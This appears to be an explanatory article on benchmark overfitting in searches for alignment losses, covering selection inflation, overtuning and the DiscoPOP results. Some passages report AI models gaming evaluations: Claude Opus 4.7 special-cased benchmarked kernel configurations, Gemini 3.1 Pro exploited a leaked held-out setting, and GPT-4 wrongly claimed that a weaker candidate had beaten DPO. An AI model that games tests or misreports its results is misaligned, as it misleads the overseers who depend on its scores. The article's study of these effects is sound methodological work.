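# Benchmark overfitting in the search for alignment objectives

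## What is being searched, and what is it scored on?

Benchmark overfitting in the search for alignment objectives happens when researchers try many ways of training a language model, keep the one with the best benchmark score, and end up with an advantage that is partly or wholly limited to that benchmark. In a typical case, someone has tried a hundred loss functions, kept the top scorer, and now wants to know whether it is any better than the loss everyone used before.

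An alignment objective, or objective for short, is the loss function or training method that developers use to make a language model behave as people want. A loss function scores how badly the model does on each training example, and training adjusts the model to lower that score. Training the same starting model on the same data with different losses gives different results, so it is worth searching for a better loss. A candidate is one objective that the search tries, together with the model trained with it.

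### Learning from preferences

Most of the losses considered here train a model on preference data. Each example contains a prompt x, an answer y_w that a rater preferred, and an answer y_l that the rater rejected (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose"). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that such comparisons are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

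Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which produces the SFT model. Preference training then starts from the SFT model. Developers also keep a frozen copy of it, called the reference model, to measure how probable each answer was before preference training.

The older way to use the triples is reinforcement learning from human feedback. It first fits a separate reward model, which predicts how much people will like an answer, and then trains the language model to earn high reward, with a penalty for straying from the reference model. A constant β sets the weight of that penalty. Rafailov and colleagues found that the separate reward model is dispensable. Under the penalised goal, the best possible model gives each answer a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times exp(reward/β). Solve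 that for the reward and it becomes β times the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a pair share a prompt, so the extra term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is βρ, where

ρ = log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)]

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model. ρ measures how much training has raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one. It is zero on every pair at the start, when the two models are identical. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, ρ is log 4, or about 1.39.

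Rafailov and colleagues turned ρ into a loss using the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula that converts a difference in reward into the probability that one answer is preferred to another. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, minimises the negative logarithm of that probability. Each step pushes the probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected answer down, with the strongest push on pairs the model still ranks the wrong way round.

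Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, then showed that DPO is one member of a large family. The general preference loss is

E[f(βρ)]

where E is the average over the preference pairs and f is a function that turns one number into a penalty. Two other well-known methods, SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) and IPO (identity preference optimization), differ from DPO only in f. The right-hand columns below work out the penalty at four values of βρ.

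| Method | f(βρ) | βρ = −1 | βρ = 0 | βρ = 1 | βρ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + exp(−βρ)) | 1.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − βρ) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| IPO | (βρ − 1)² | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The methods differ on the right, where the preferred answer is already well ahead. The DPO penalty keeps shrinking as the gap widens, so training keeps pushing the gap wider. The SLiC penalty has reached zero, so training on that pair stops. The IPO penalty has started to rise again, so training narrows the gap. As Tang and colleagues point out, when the preferences are clear-cut the DPO loss drives the gap towards infinity, a failure that the inventors of IPO had in mind.

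These formulas are slightly tidied versions of the originals, and *3D-Properties* (2024) gives the earlier forms. Its IPO differs from the table's only by a constant factor, but its SLiC compares the raw probabilities of the two answers without a reference model and has an extra term that keeps raising the probability of the preferred answer. A reader who sees "SLiC" in a list of baselines should therefore check which version the experimenters ran.

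Once the loss has this form, the search is over f, and there are many functions to choose from. Tang and colleagues ask that f slope downwards at zero, so that training starts in the right direction. They also list three textbook classification losses (exponential, truncated quadratic and Savage) that nobody had yet turned into a preference method. Researchers have kept designing new losses by hand, some of which depend on quantities besides ρ. *AMaPO* (2025), which also proposes a new loss, reviews one variant that uses an outside reward model to set a separate margin for each pair, and another that doesn't use pairs.

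### Two loops

Any search of this kind has an inner and an outer loop. The inner loop takes one candidate loss and trains a model on it. The outer loop scores the trained model and uses the score to decide which loss to try next.

In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to search for a loss function and named the result DiscoPOP. In the outer loop, GPT-4 received a list of established losses with their scores and wrote a new loss as code. If the code failed a unit test, GPT-4 received the error message and tried again. In the inner loop, the researchers took an existing DPO training recipe, replaced only the DPO loss with the new one, and trained an SFT version of Gemma 7B, a small open model from Google, on a public preference dataset. They then scored the trained model on a benchmark and added the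 score to GPT-4's prompt for the next round. They evaluated about a hundred losses this way.

The outer loop doesn't have to involve a language model. Lu and colleagues cite earlier searches in which genetic algorithms recombined pieces of a hand-made programming language, and others in which an evolutionary method adjusted the weights of a neural network that served as the loss. A person can also run the outer loop by hand. A student who trains with six values of β and keeps the best one has done so, even if the write-up doesn't call it a search.

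In all of these, the outer loop has little information to guide it. The inner loop minimizes E[f(βρ)] on the preference pairs, and the outer loop searches the f it can reach for a high benchmark score. Neither objective accounts for how people would get on with the model in ordinary use, except to the extent that the preference pairs and the benchmark represent it. The outer loop is thus a second round of fitting, with the benchmark as its training data, and it can also fit the benchmark's peculiarities.

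### Three kinds of data

A search needs three datasets. The training data are the preference pairs that the inner loop learns from. The search benchmark is the evaluation used to select candidates. The held-out evaluation plays no part in choosing or refining candidates, so a gain that also appears there has transferred.

Machine learning has older names for the second and third of these, validation set and test set, and a rule that a test set used to make a choice becomes a validation set. A candidate's score on eighty questions depends partly on how good it is and partly on whether those questions happened to suit it. For a candidate fixed in advance, luck is as likely to help as to hurt, so the score is a fair estimate. But if someone looks at a hundred scores and keeps the highest, the winner is more likely to have had good luck than bad, and its score comes out too high (selection inflation).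 This happens even if no model trains on the questions.

Whether a benchmark is held out depends on whether anyone looked at its score before deciding what to keep, not on what it is called, so the same benchmark can be held out for one decision and not for the next. Lu and colleagues were fairly careful about this. They called their search benchmark a validation task and tested a shortlist of losses on separate tasks: single-turn dialogue, summaries of Reddit posts, and film reviews. Yet they singled out DiscoPOP from that shortlist partly because it did consistently well on those separate tasks, so for that last choice the held-out tests served partly as validation. The dialogue test used new prompts, but GPT-4 graded both it and the search benchmark, so the grader was not held out.

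### The benchmarks and their judges

The four benchmarks that recur in this literature all pose open-ended requests, so a program can't check the replies against an answer key. Human grading is slow and expensive, so three of the four use a judge model, a language model that evaluates the replies. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of judge: those that pick the better of two answers, those that score a single answer, and those that grade with a reference solution.

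The judge compares pairs of answers, and the win rate is the share of prompts on which it prefers the model's answer to a fixed reference answer. A model compared with itself scores 50 per cent. A win rate is hard to interpret without knowing which model wrote the reference answers. The DPO model that Lu and colleagues trained as a baseline won 11.23 per cent of the time against GPT-4 and 78.72 per cent against its own SFT model.

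**MT-Bench**, introduced by Zheng and colleagues, has 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, reasoning, maths and coding. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which each sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 marks each turn out of 10, and the benchmark score is the average of the 160 marks, so one extra mark on one turn raises the score by about 0.006. DiscoPOP used MT-Bench as its search benchmark. *FairJudge* (2026), a paper on training judge models, cites MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena as sources of the standard protocols.

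**AlpacaEval 2.0** has 805 single-turn instructions, chosen to resemble what visitors typed into the public demo of Alpaca, an early chat model. GPT-4 Turbo both writes the reference answers and judges the comparisons. For each instruction it returns a probability that the tested model's answer is better than the reference, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) explains that the benchmark began as a quick check for people developing models and later became a public leaderboard. Since judges tend to favour longer answers, the benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate, which estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long.

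**Arena-Hard-Auto** (or Arena-Hard) was designed to provide harder questions without anyone writing them by hand. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) took 200,000 prompts that users had typed into Chatbot Arena and sorted them into about 4,000 topics. They had GPT-4 Turbo rate each prompt on seven qualities, such as specificity and complexity, then drew 500 prompts from the higher-rated topics. A judge compares each answer with one from an early version of GPT-4 on a five-point scale, then repeats the comparison with the order reversed. Among twenty leading models, MT-Bench could separate only 22.6 per cent of the possible pairs with confidence, against 87.4 per cent for Arena-Hard. This difference matters for searches because candidates from a single search share a starting model and a dataset, so they are presumably much more alike than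 twenty models from rival companies.

The second version of Arena-Hard has 500 new hard prompts and 250 for creative writing, with GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 as the judge, according to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* keeps data from the original version for research, with verdicts on 72 models for all 500 of the original prompts.

MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are natural search benchmarks because they are cheap. Li and colleagues put the cost of evaluating one model at $10 for MT-Bench or AlpacaEval and $20 for Arena-Hard, so judging a hundred candidates in a search would cost $1,000 or $2,000, depending on the benchmark.

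**Chatbot Arena** ranks models by human votes. A visitor to the site types any prompt and gets answers from two unnamed models. The visitor then votes for one answer, for a tie or for "both are bad", and learns the models' names only afterwards (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). The site converts the votes into chess-style ratings. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reported 240,000 votes about a year after the site started, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported more than three million. The ranking still includes the newest commercial models. *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site IT之家, lists two versions of Google's Gemini 4 at the top in the second week of November, with 1526 and 1522 points, and treats the gap as a tie.

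The other three benchmarks are in effect cheaper approximations of Chatbot Arena, and their makers advertise how closely they reproduce its ranking. Dubois and colleagues took it as their standard but thought that live human votes cost too much for anyone to use it in developing models. Large companies have nevertheless found a way to do so. The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims* reports the finding that Meta privately tested at least 27 versions on the platform before it released Llama 4, and that providers could publish their best version and withdraw the others. LMArena, the organisation that runs the site, disputes the study's claims. But its own funding announcement, LMArena (2026), names OpenAI, Google and xAI among the firms that use its evaluations to improve their models. A firm that does this is using Chatbot Arena as a search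 benchmark with human judges.

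## Why does the best of many candidates score higher than it should?

A winning score usually contains some luck, and a short calculation shows how much to expect. Write the score of candidate i as

x_i = q_i + e_i

where q_i is the candidate's true quality and e_i is noise. True quality here means the average score over endless fresh training runs and fresh questions of the same kind. The noise averages zero and has standard deviation σ. It comes from several places at once: the questions that happen to be in the benchmark, the seed of the training run, and any randomness in the model's answers or the judge's verdicts.

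### Equally good candidates

Suppose N candidates have exactly the same quality, and each score includes independent, normally distributed noise. If Φ(z) is the probability that one noise term is below z standard deviations, the probability that all N are below it is Φ(z)^N. For N = 100, this probability is one half at z = 2.46, so the best score has an even chance of being more than 2.46 standard deviations above the candidates' true quality. The best score's average is slightly higher, at 2.51 standard deviations above true quality, because occasional very large noise values raise it.

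If someone searches a hundred equally good losses, the highest score will therefore be, on average, 2.51σ above the mean, and that entire gap is selection inflation.

| Candidates tried | 2 | 6 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected lead of the best score, in units of σ | 0.56 | 1.27 | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

The inflation grows quickly over the first few candidates and slowly after that. Trying six values of β already produces half the inflation of searching over a hundred losses.

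A hundred models that were each exactly as good as AlpacaEval's reference model would each have a true win rate of 50 per cent. If the judge gave a plain win or loss on each of the 805 prompts, chance alone would give their measured win rates a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, and the best of the hundred would score about 54.4 per cent.

That figure is too high if the models do well and badly on the same prompts. Because all candidates answer the same prompts, a set that is hard for all of them lowers every score without favouring any candidate. Only noise that differs between candidates can change which one scores highest. If half of the noise variance is common to all candidates, the expected lead falls from 2.51σ to 1.77σ, or from 4.4 points to about 3.1 in the AlpacaEval example.

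N should also include the attempts that nobody wrote down. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2025) points out that people who try different ways of preparing their data, such as different treatments of missing values, are also tuning their model. They often don't realise this, so they don't report those trials or account for them when they evaluate the result. The same applies in preference training when someone changes the learning rate after a disappointing score.

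### Candidates that really differ

Usually some candidates are better than others. Let their true qualities follow a bell curve too, with standard deviation τ around the average candidate. The scores now vary for two reasons, and their variance is τ² + σ². On average, the real share of a candidate's lead equals the real share of this variance:

expected true lead = observed lead × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

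The formula holds for the winner as well as for a candidate picked at random, because under these assumptions the other candidates' scores give no information about the winner's quality beyond its own score.

Suppose that τ = 0.5 and σ = 1, so the noise is twice as large as the real differences. The fraction is then 0.25/1.25, or one fifth. The scores have a standard deviation of √1.25, about 1.12, so the best of a hundred leads the average by 2.51 × 1.12, or about 2.8. Its expected true lead is one fifth of that, or 0.56, and the other four fifths of the apparent gain is luck.

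The search was still worth running. Picking a candidate at random would have given an expected true lead of zero, and picking the one with the highest true quality would have given about 1.25. The table compares two ways of putting more resources into the same search.

| Search | Observed lead | Expected true lead |
|---|---|---|
| 100 candidates, scored once each | 2.80 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 candidates, scored once each | 3.62 | 0.72 |
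| 100 candidates, scored four times each with fresh seeds and questions | 1.77 | 0.89 |

The 900 extra candidates add 0.16 to the winner's true lead and 0.66 to the inflation in its score. Scoring the original 100 candidates four times each takes less than half as many evaluations as scoring all 1,000 once, and it finds a better winner, though that winner's score is much lower.

The formula measures the lead over the average candidate, but published papers report the lead over a baseline such as DPO, which may be better than most of the candidates if it is well tuned. If the baseline's true quality were 0.6 above the candidates' average, the winner in the first row would probably be slightly worse than the baseline but appear to beat it by more than two points. The benefit also depends on what the researchers keep. A lucky training run can produce a model that really is better, and researchers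 who keep that model keep the benefit, but those who keep only the loss function have to train again and will probably be less lucky.

The bell curve for true quality is also an assumption, and it practically rules out a rare loss far better than all the others. If such losses exist, a very high score is more believable than the formula implies.

### Overtuning

Under these assumptions, the candidate with the higher score is always more likely to be the better one, however exaggerated its score. But in a particular run, a search can move from a good candidate to a worse one because the worse one scored higher by chance. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) call this overtuning in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*. They study searches over hyperparameters, which are settings, such as β, that a developer fixes before training starts.

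The leader at any point in such a search is the candidate with the lowest validation error so far. Overtuning is the leader's test error minus the lowest test error of any leader up to that point. It differs from meta-overfitting, which is the leader's test error minus its own validation error. A hypothetical search with three successive leaders shows how the two measures differ.

| | First leader | Second leader | Third leader |
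|---|---|---|---|
| Validation error (%) | 20 | 15 | 12 |
| Test error (%) | 22 | 18 | 19 |

When the search ends, meta-overfitting is 19 − 12 = 7 points and overtuning is 19 − 18 = 1 point. If the third leader's test error had been 17, meta-overfitting would have been 5 points and overtuning would have been zero, because the search would have ended on the leader with the lowest test error.

Schneider and colleagues consider overtuning more important than meta-overfitting for someone running a search, since validation scores serve mainly to rank candidates and their absolute level hardly matters. That is reasonable for the person choosing, but someone reading a leaderboard or an abstract takes the absolute level as the result, and meta-overfitting is the amount by which that result is too high.

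To compare overtuning across tasks, they divide it by the largest test improvement any leader made over the first candidate. In the example this relative overtuning is 1/(22 − 18), so the search lost a quarter of what it had gained. They call overtuning severe when this value is above 1, which means the search ended with a candidate that does worse on the test than the first one.

They then computed this for the public records of seven large tuning studies, leaving out the 38.5 per cent of runs in which no leader improved the test score by more than 0.001, because the ratio is unstable there. Of the remaining runs, about 60 per cent showed no overtuning, 70 per cent lost less than a tenth of their gain, and 10 per cent were severe. So only about 55 per cent of all runs found a gain of more than 0.001 and kept at least some of it. The studies differed a lot. One had almost no overtuning, while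 two had it in more than half of their runs and severe cases in more than 15 per cent.

One of the seven studies varied its conditions systematically, so Schneider and colleagues could look for causes in its 14,400 runs of 500 random candidates each. Longer searches were more likely to overtune, though the effect levelled off. Flexible learning methods overtuned more than a simple linear one. More data reduced overtuning, and so did averaging the validation score over several splits of the data. The worst combination was a single split of the smallest dataset, which had 500 rows and used a fifth of them for validation. That left 100 validation cases, about as many as the 80 questions in MT-Bench.

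AI agents that run their own experiments can make the same mistake. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, gave five such agents a series of modelling tasks and scored every solution on hidden data afterwards. They define selection regret as the best hidden score among an agent's solutions minus the hidden score of the one it finally chose. Some agents found a strong solution early and later replaced it with an overfitted one because the development scores were unreliable. Selection regret somewhat overstates what the agent gave up, because the best of many hidden scores is also partly due to luck.

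### Feedback without seeing the questions

The calculations above assume that the candidates were chosen before anyone saw any scores. Many searches, including the one that produced DiscoPOP, instead reuse the benchmark adaptively, meaning that earlier scores influence the next candidate.

Suppose a model can have a habit, such as opening each answer with a summary, that helps on half of all possible questions and does equal harm on the other half, so its true value is zero. On a particular set of 80 questions, though, it will help slightly more or slightly less often than it hurts. A search can test the model with and without the habit, keep the version that scores higher, and move on to the next habit. Each step keeps a small gain due to chance, and these gains add up. The final model does unusually well on those 80 questions, even though the search never had access to them.

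Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, works out how far this can go when the only feedback is which of two candidates scored higher. With n test items and k comparisons, the inflation can grow in proportion to √(k/n). For a fixed list of k candidates it grows only in proportion to √(log k / n), which is far slower. Gallego also proves a limit in the other direction. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured score exceeds the true one by no more than

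B √( [(k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)] / 2n )

where B is the width of the scoring scale and k counts the bits of feedback, one for each comparison. For a fixed list of k candidates, the standard version of this bound has ln k in place of (k + 1) ln 2. On the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval, with 95 per cent confidence, a list of a hundred candidates could overstate the winner's win rate by at most 7 points. A hundred rounds of adaptive search could overstate it by up to 21.

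These guarantees cover the worst case, and a typical search should do much better. Reaching the worst case requires candidates that can behave differently on each test item. A computer program can do this with an if-statement, but a loss function can't, because it acts only on the training pairs and affects benchmark answers indirectly, through the model's general behaviour. However, most searches return a full score each time instead of a single bit, which weakens the guarantee. Defences such as the reusable holdout and the Ladder limit the information each benchmark query returns.

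Evidence from ordinary tuning is mixed. Schneider and colleagues describe two earlier studies of whether longer adaptive searches widen the gap between validation and test scores. One found no relation on 17 datasets, and the other found a positive relation on 64. In the larger study, bigger validation sets reduced the inflation from picking a winner, but inflation from adapting to the scores could persist. Their own analysis compares random search with two versions of Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model of earlier scores to propose the next candidate. The adaptive methods overtuned slightly more often but lost less when they did, and one of them found better candidates than random search. Adapting to earlier scores can therefore lead to a better winner even when it makes the winning score less trustworthy.

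### Five reasons why a gain fails to transfer

Noise is one reason a gain may disappear on a new test, and the only one that more questions or seeds will fix.

| Cause | Where the gain repeats | Where it shrinks or vanishes |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Nowhere reliably | New seeds, or new questions from the same benchmark |
| Benchmark-specific gain | New seeds and new questions from the same benchmark | Other tests of the same behaviour |
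| A flattered judge | Other tests with the same judge model | Human ratings, or a judge with different tastes |
| Dependence on one model or setting | The model, data and settings of the search | Another base model, dataset or training set-up |
| A leak or tampering | Any test with the same leak or loophole | The same test after someone closes it |

Gallego's experiments isolate several of these because they have very little noise. Three commercial language models rewrote kernels, short programs that run on a graphics chip, to make them faster. In each round the model proposed one new version, and a loop kept it only if it scored higher on a few fixed configurations. Gallego then tested the winner on a configuration not used in the search. Each timing was the median of repeated measurements, and for kernels limited by computation, repeat scores varied by less than one per cent. Gallego did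 not prompt the models to exploit the test.

One winning kernel, for a cryptographic calculation called a sumcheck, ran 8.14 times as fast as the original. Every configuration in the search used polynomials of degree 2, and Claude Opus 4.7 had written a fast route for only that case. On the held-out configuration, which used degree 3, the kernel was 10 per cent slower than the original. The speed-up was specific to the benchmark, but it was real and would have appeared in every repeat of the same measurements.

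Dependence on a setting can be harder to spot. In another task, the same model rewrote a multiplication routine and made the kernel 2.1 times as fast in the measured mode. The new code contained no special case for the benchmark. But the held-out mode used the routine fifteen times per thread instead of three, so the chip ran out of its fastest storage and the kernel fell to about a third of its original speed.

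Leaked details of the held-out test make a failed transfer look like a success. Three of the task descriptions revealed the held-out configuration by mistake. One disclosed that the final test would use the SHAKE128 hash function, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a dedicated branch for it, which passed the held-out test easily. Gallego reran the three tasks with and without the leaked details, and the models wrote branches that depended on them only when they had those details. In one case, removing the leak lowered the held-out result from 2.31 to 0.68 times the original speed.

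Tampering requires a system that can interfere with its own score. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, searched for intrinsic rewards, which are points a reinforcement-learning agent receives for events such as picking up an object, beyond the reward for finishing its task. The winning reward was based on satisfying "needs" that start each episode half full. Metoyer then retrained agents with an added action that set all the needs to zero without penalty and immediately gave them the reward. On one task, the average success rate over training dropped from 0.829 to 0.136, lower than for agents with no intrinsic reward. The action hadn't existed during the search, so running more seeds in the original environment could not have exposed the problem.

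When a language model does the grading, a search can raise scores by exploiting the grader's biases, a problem related to reward over-optimisation. If the grader favours confident answers, the search can raise scores by producing confident models, and testing them on thousands of extra prompts will only measure that bias more precisely. These experiments did not have this problem because a clock or a completed task provided the score.

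### How often it happened in other searches

Published results from several 2026 searches include both the score that guided the search and a later score. None of these searches concerned alignment objectives, so the results give only a rough idea of what to expect.

The mildest case comes from Kitharidis, Veenman and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Executable Pipeline Programs for AutoML with Language Models*. A language model wrote and revised programs that make predictions from tables of data, with a hundred candidates per run. The researchers compared the final program with the model's first one in 611 runs. The median gain was 3.21 percentage points on validation data and 2.95 on held-out data, so about nine tenths of the typical gain carried over. The final program beat the first in 609 runs on validation data and 586 on held-out data.

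That comparison was favourable for two reasons. The starting point was a first draft, which is easier to improve on than an established method. The held-out data were also not completely separate from the search. The researchers used ten-fold cross-validation, in which each row of a table is a test row once and a training row nine times, and averaged the search score over all ten folds. Most of the final test rows had therefore already helped to score candidates in other folds.

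In Gallego's kernel searches, 37 of 53 winning programs kept their advantage on the held-out configuration and 16 did not. A simple binomial calculation puts the underlying failure rate between about 20 and 44 per cent. Gallego examined each failure. Nine came from code tuned to the measured configurations, two from code that gave wrong results in cases the search never ran, and three from a general strategy that suited only the measured data. The remaining two were harmless because the original program was already close to the hardware's limit on the held-out configuration, which left little to gain. Four of the 37 successes had a branch written for the held-out configuration. The observed failure rate of 30 per cent is therefore too high because it includes the two harmless cases, and too low because it leaves out these four programs.

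Metoyer's searches for intrinsic rewards were much noisier. Each candidate was a set of twelve numbers, scored by its average result on two small grid-world tasks with three seeds each. One search drew 120 candidates at random. The other tried 120 using CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that draws candidates in batches and shifts each new batch towards the previous best scorers. Metoyer then retrained agents on the top three candidates from each search, with ten fresh seeds per task.

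| Search method | Score in the search | Score on fresh seeds |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 0.707 | 0.587 |
| CMA-ES | 0.692 | 0.596 |
| CMA-ES | 0.676 | 0.497 |
| Random search | 0.610 | 0.632 |
| Random search | 0.584 | 0.626 |
| Random search | 0.510 | 0.619 |

Every CMA-ES finalist's score fell and every random-search finalist's score rose, which reversed the order of the two groups. Selection inflation would explain why the CMA-ES scores fell, but it would lead us to expect the random-search scores to fall too. Metoyer suggests that the change of seeds may be responsible but did not test this. If the fresh seeds were easier, they would have raised all six scores, and the inflation in the CMA-ES results would be larger than it looks.

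Metoyer later retested the best finalist from each search with another twenty seeds per task. The random-search winner, whose original 0.632 was the best of three scores, averaged about 0.58, and the CMA-ES winner averaged about 0.59. On a held-out task, the CMA-ES winner did clearly better, scoring 0.457 against 0.298, while agents without an intrinsic reward scored only 0.004. The CMA-ES winner's original score was too high, but the search had still found something useful.

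*Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists* (Lu, Konan and Liu, 2026) describes a larger project, but it offers less evidence on this question than its size suggests. The project converted 1,000 machine-learning papers into tasks for AI agents, each with a visible evaluation set that the agent can use freely and a hidden one to detect overfitting. On ten of these tasks, agents beat the reproduced method from the paper in 84 per cent of attempts when they started from its code and in 74 per cent when they started from scratch. But these percentages are based on a score that averages the visible and hidden results, so a large gain on the visible set can outweigh a small loss on the hidden one. Measuring how often visible gains carry over to the hidden set would require separate results for each.

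### Benchmarks that survived heavy reuse

Researchers have used some benchmarks thousands of times without obvious harm, which is a serious objection to worrying about benchmark overfitting. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test images for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark that the field had used for years to compare models. The models were less accurate on the new images, but those that had done better on the old test generally did better on the new one too. In the same year Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues examined contests on Kaggle, a site where entrants compete to make the best predictions and can check their entries repeatedly against a public test set. According to Schneider and colleagues, Roelofs's team found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

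These results show that reuse alone doesn't necessarily ruin a benchmark. But searches for alignment objectives differ in several ways, the first being that they use much smaller test sets. ImageNet accuracy is usually measured on 50,000 images, which gives a model with 75 per cent accuracy a sampling error of about 0.2 percentage points. A win rate measured on 805 prompts has a sampling error of up to 1.8 points, and MT-Bench has even fewer prompts.

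The models on ImageNet also came from many groups and represented years of progress. If the real differences between models are three times as large as the noise, the formula for the true lead implies that 9/10 of the measured lead is real, and the ranking will stay mostly accurate however often people use the test. The candidates in a single search are much more similar, so they may be closer to the case in which only a fifth of the lead is real.

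The form of the answers may matter too. Schneider and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that reuse causes less overfitting when each question has many possible answers. ImageNet has a thousand categories, whereas a pairwise judge chooses between two answers. ImageNet's labels are also fixed, so a model can't raise its score by adopting a style that a judge prefers.

Automation alone doesn't explain why some gains disappear on held-out data. Kitharidis and colleagues and Gallego both let language models write programs and selected them by score. About 96 per cent of Kitharidis and colleagues' runs improved on held-out data, compared with 70 per cent of Gallego's winning kernels. The choice of held-out test probably explains much of the difference. Gallego deliberately changed the conditions, while Kitharidis and colleagues tested on more rows from the same tables. The new ImageNet pictures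 were likewise meant to resemble the old ones, and a Kaggle contest normally draws its public and private test sets from the same data. Tests on similar data can reveal gains that came from noise or from adaptation to particular items, but they can't show whether a gain would survive a different kind of test, a different judge or a different base model.

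## What happened when preference losses were searched on MT-Bench?

The DiscoPOP search tested candidate alignment objectives, and Lu and colleagues published the winners' scores on both MT-Bench and other tests. GPT-4 wrote about a hundred losses, guided by the MT-Bench scores of the earlier ones. Each training run took roughly half an hour on eight GPUs, so the whole search needed about 400 GPU-hours. Each run made only about 110 weight updates, from two passes through some 7,000 preference pairs in batches of 128. Every candidate used β = 0.05.

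GPT-4 began with the scores of four established losses, the best of which was DPO at 7.888. In the one run whose log the researchers printed, only one of the first 14 scored candidates beat DPO, and four more attempts failed the unit test. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation with each new loss, and in several of these it misread the earlier results. After one candidate scored 7.738, for example, it wrote that the candidate had slightly outperformed the DPO baseline. A search that keeps the best of many tries can succeed despite such mistakes, since a wrong lesson wastes little more than one run, but the explanations make the search look more reasoned than it was.

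From all their runs, Lu and colleagues listed seven losses that beat DPO on MT-Bench. They chose one, the "log ratio modulated loss" (LRML), and renamed it DiscoPOP.

### The DiscoPOP loss

DiscoPOP blends two penalties:

f(βρ) = (1 − w) log(1 + exp(−βρ)) + w exp(−βρ)

w = 1 / (1 + exp(−βρ/0.05))

The first penalty is DPO's, also called the logistic loss. The second is the exponential loss, one of the textbook losses that Tang and colleagues had listed as untried. The weight w is close to 0 for pairs where the model has moved towards the rejected answer and close to 1 for pairs where it has moved towards the preferred one. It changes abruptly, rising from 0.02 at ρ = −4 to 0.98 at ρ = 4 when β = 0.05. So DiscoPOP is nearly the same as DPO on the first kind of pair and nearly a pure exponential loss on the second.

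| Loss | βρ = −1 | βρ = −0.1 | βρ = 0 | βρ = 0.1 | βρ = 1 | βρ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.31 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| DiscoPOP | 1.31 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.14 |

The exponential part of the loss has a larger gradient than DPO on pairs where training has already made the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. The gradient is about 1.4 times as large at βρ = 1, and the difference has mostly disappeared by βρ = 2.

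In the middle of the table, between about −0.12 and 0.07, the DiscoPOP penalty rises, so training there moves the model towards the rejected answer. Every pair starts at zero, inside this range, so the first updates push the wrong way. Tang and colleagues' condition that f should slope downwards at zero is meant to prevent this. Lu and colleagues noticed the odd shape and suggested that it might help, perhaps by adding randomness to training.

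Lu and colleagues also checked which pairs fell on the bump when they trained a small model to write positive film reviews. Only 1.35 per cent did, and the two answers in those pairs were closer in quality, with an average gap of 0.98 on a sentiment classifier's scale, against 3.90 for the rest. They take this as support for the idea that noisy or mislabelled pairs fall on the bump. A simpler explanation is that training changes the probabilities of similar answers by similar amounts, which keeps ρ near zero under any loss.

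### Scores on and off the search benchmark

Lu and colleagues tested all seven losses on AlpacaEval 2.0, against answers from GPT-4 and the SFT model. They also retrained the SFT model with each loss on about 8,000 pairs of Reddit post summaries (the TL;DR dataset) and had GPT-4 compare the new summaries with ones people had preferred. The win rates below are length-controlled.

| Loss | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval vs GPT-4 (%) | AlpacaEval vs SFT (%) | TL;DR vs human (%) |
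|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 7.888 | 12.81 | 63.34 | 82.82 |
| DBAQL | 7.978 | 11.41 | 54.40 | 78.68 |
| AQL | 7.953 | 13.63 | 60.94 | 68.89 |
| PADLL | 7.941 | 14.89 | 64.14 | 76.13 |
| AQFL | 7.931 | 15.55 | 64.41 | 76.23 |
| CELL | 7.925 | 12.26 | 57.48 | 73.72 |
| DiscoPOP | 7.916 | 14.78 | 65.18 | 81.88 |
| PFL | 7.900 | 10.67 | 56.14 | 69.23 |
| Average of the seven | 7.935 | 13.31 | 60.38 | 74.97 |

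All seven losses beat DPO on MT-Bench, the benchmark used to select them. On AlpacaEval, four had higher win rates than DPO against GPT-4, and three did against the SFT model. None beat DPO on the summaries. DBAQL, which scored highest on MT-Bench, did worse than DPO on all three held-out measures and came last of the seven against the SFT model.

The bottom row is probably the fairest measure of transfer, because Lu and colleagues appear to have chosen the seven losses by MT-Bench score alone, so luck on the other tests didn't affect the choice. As a group, the seven score 0.05 higher than DPO on MT-Bench. On AlpacaEval, they score half a point higher than DPO against GPT-4 but 3 points lower against the SFT model. On the summaries, they score nearly 8 points lower.

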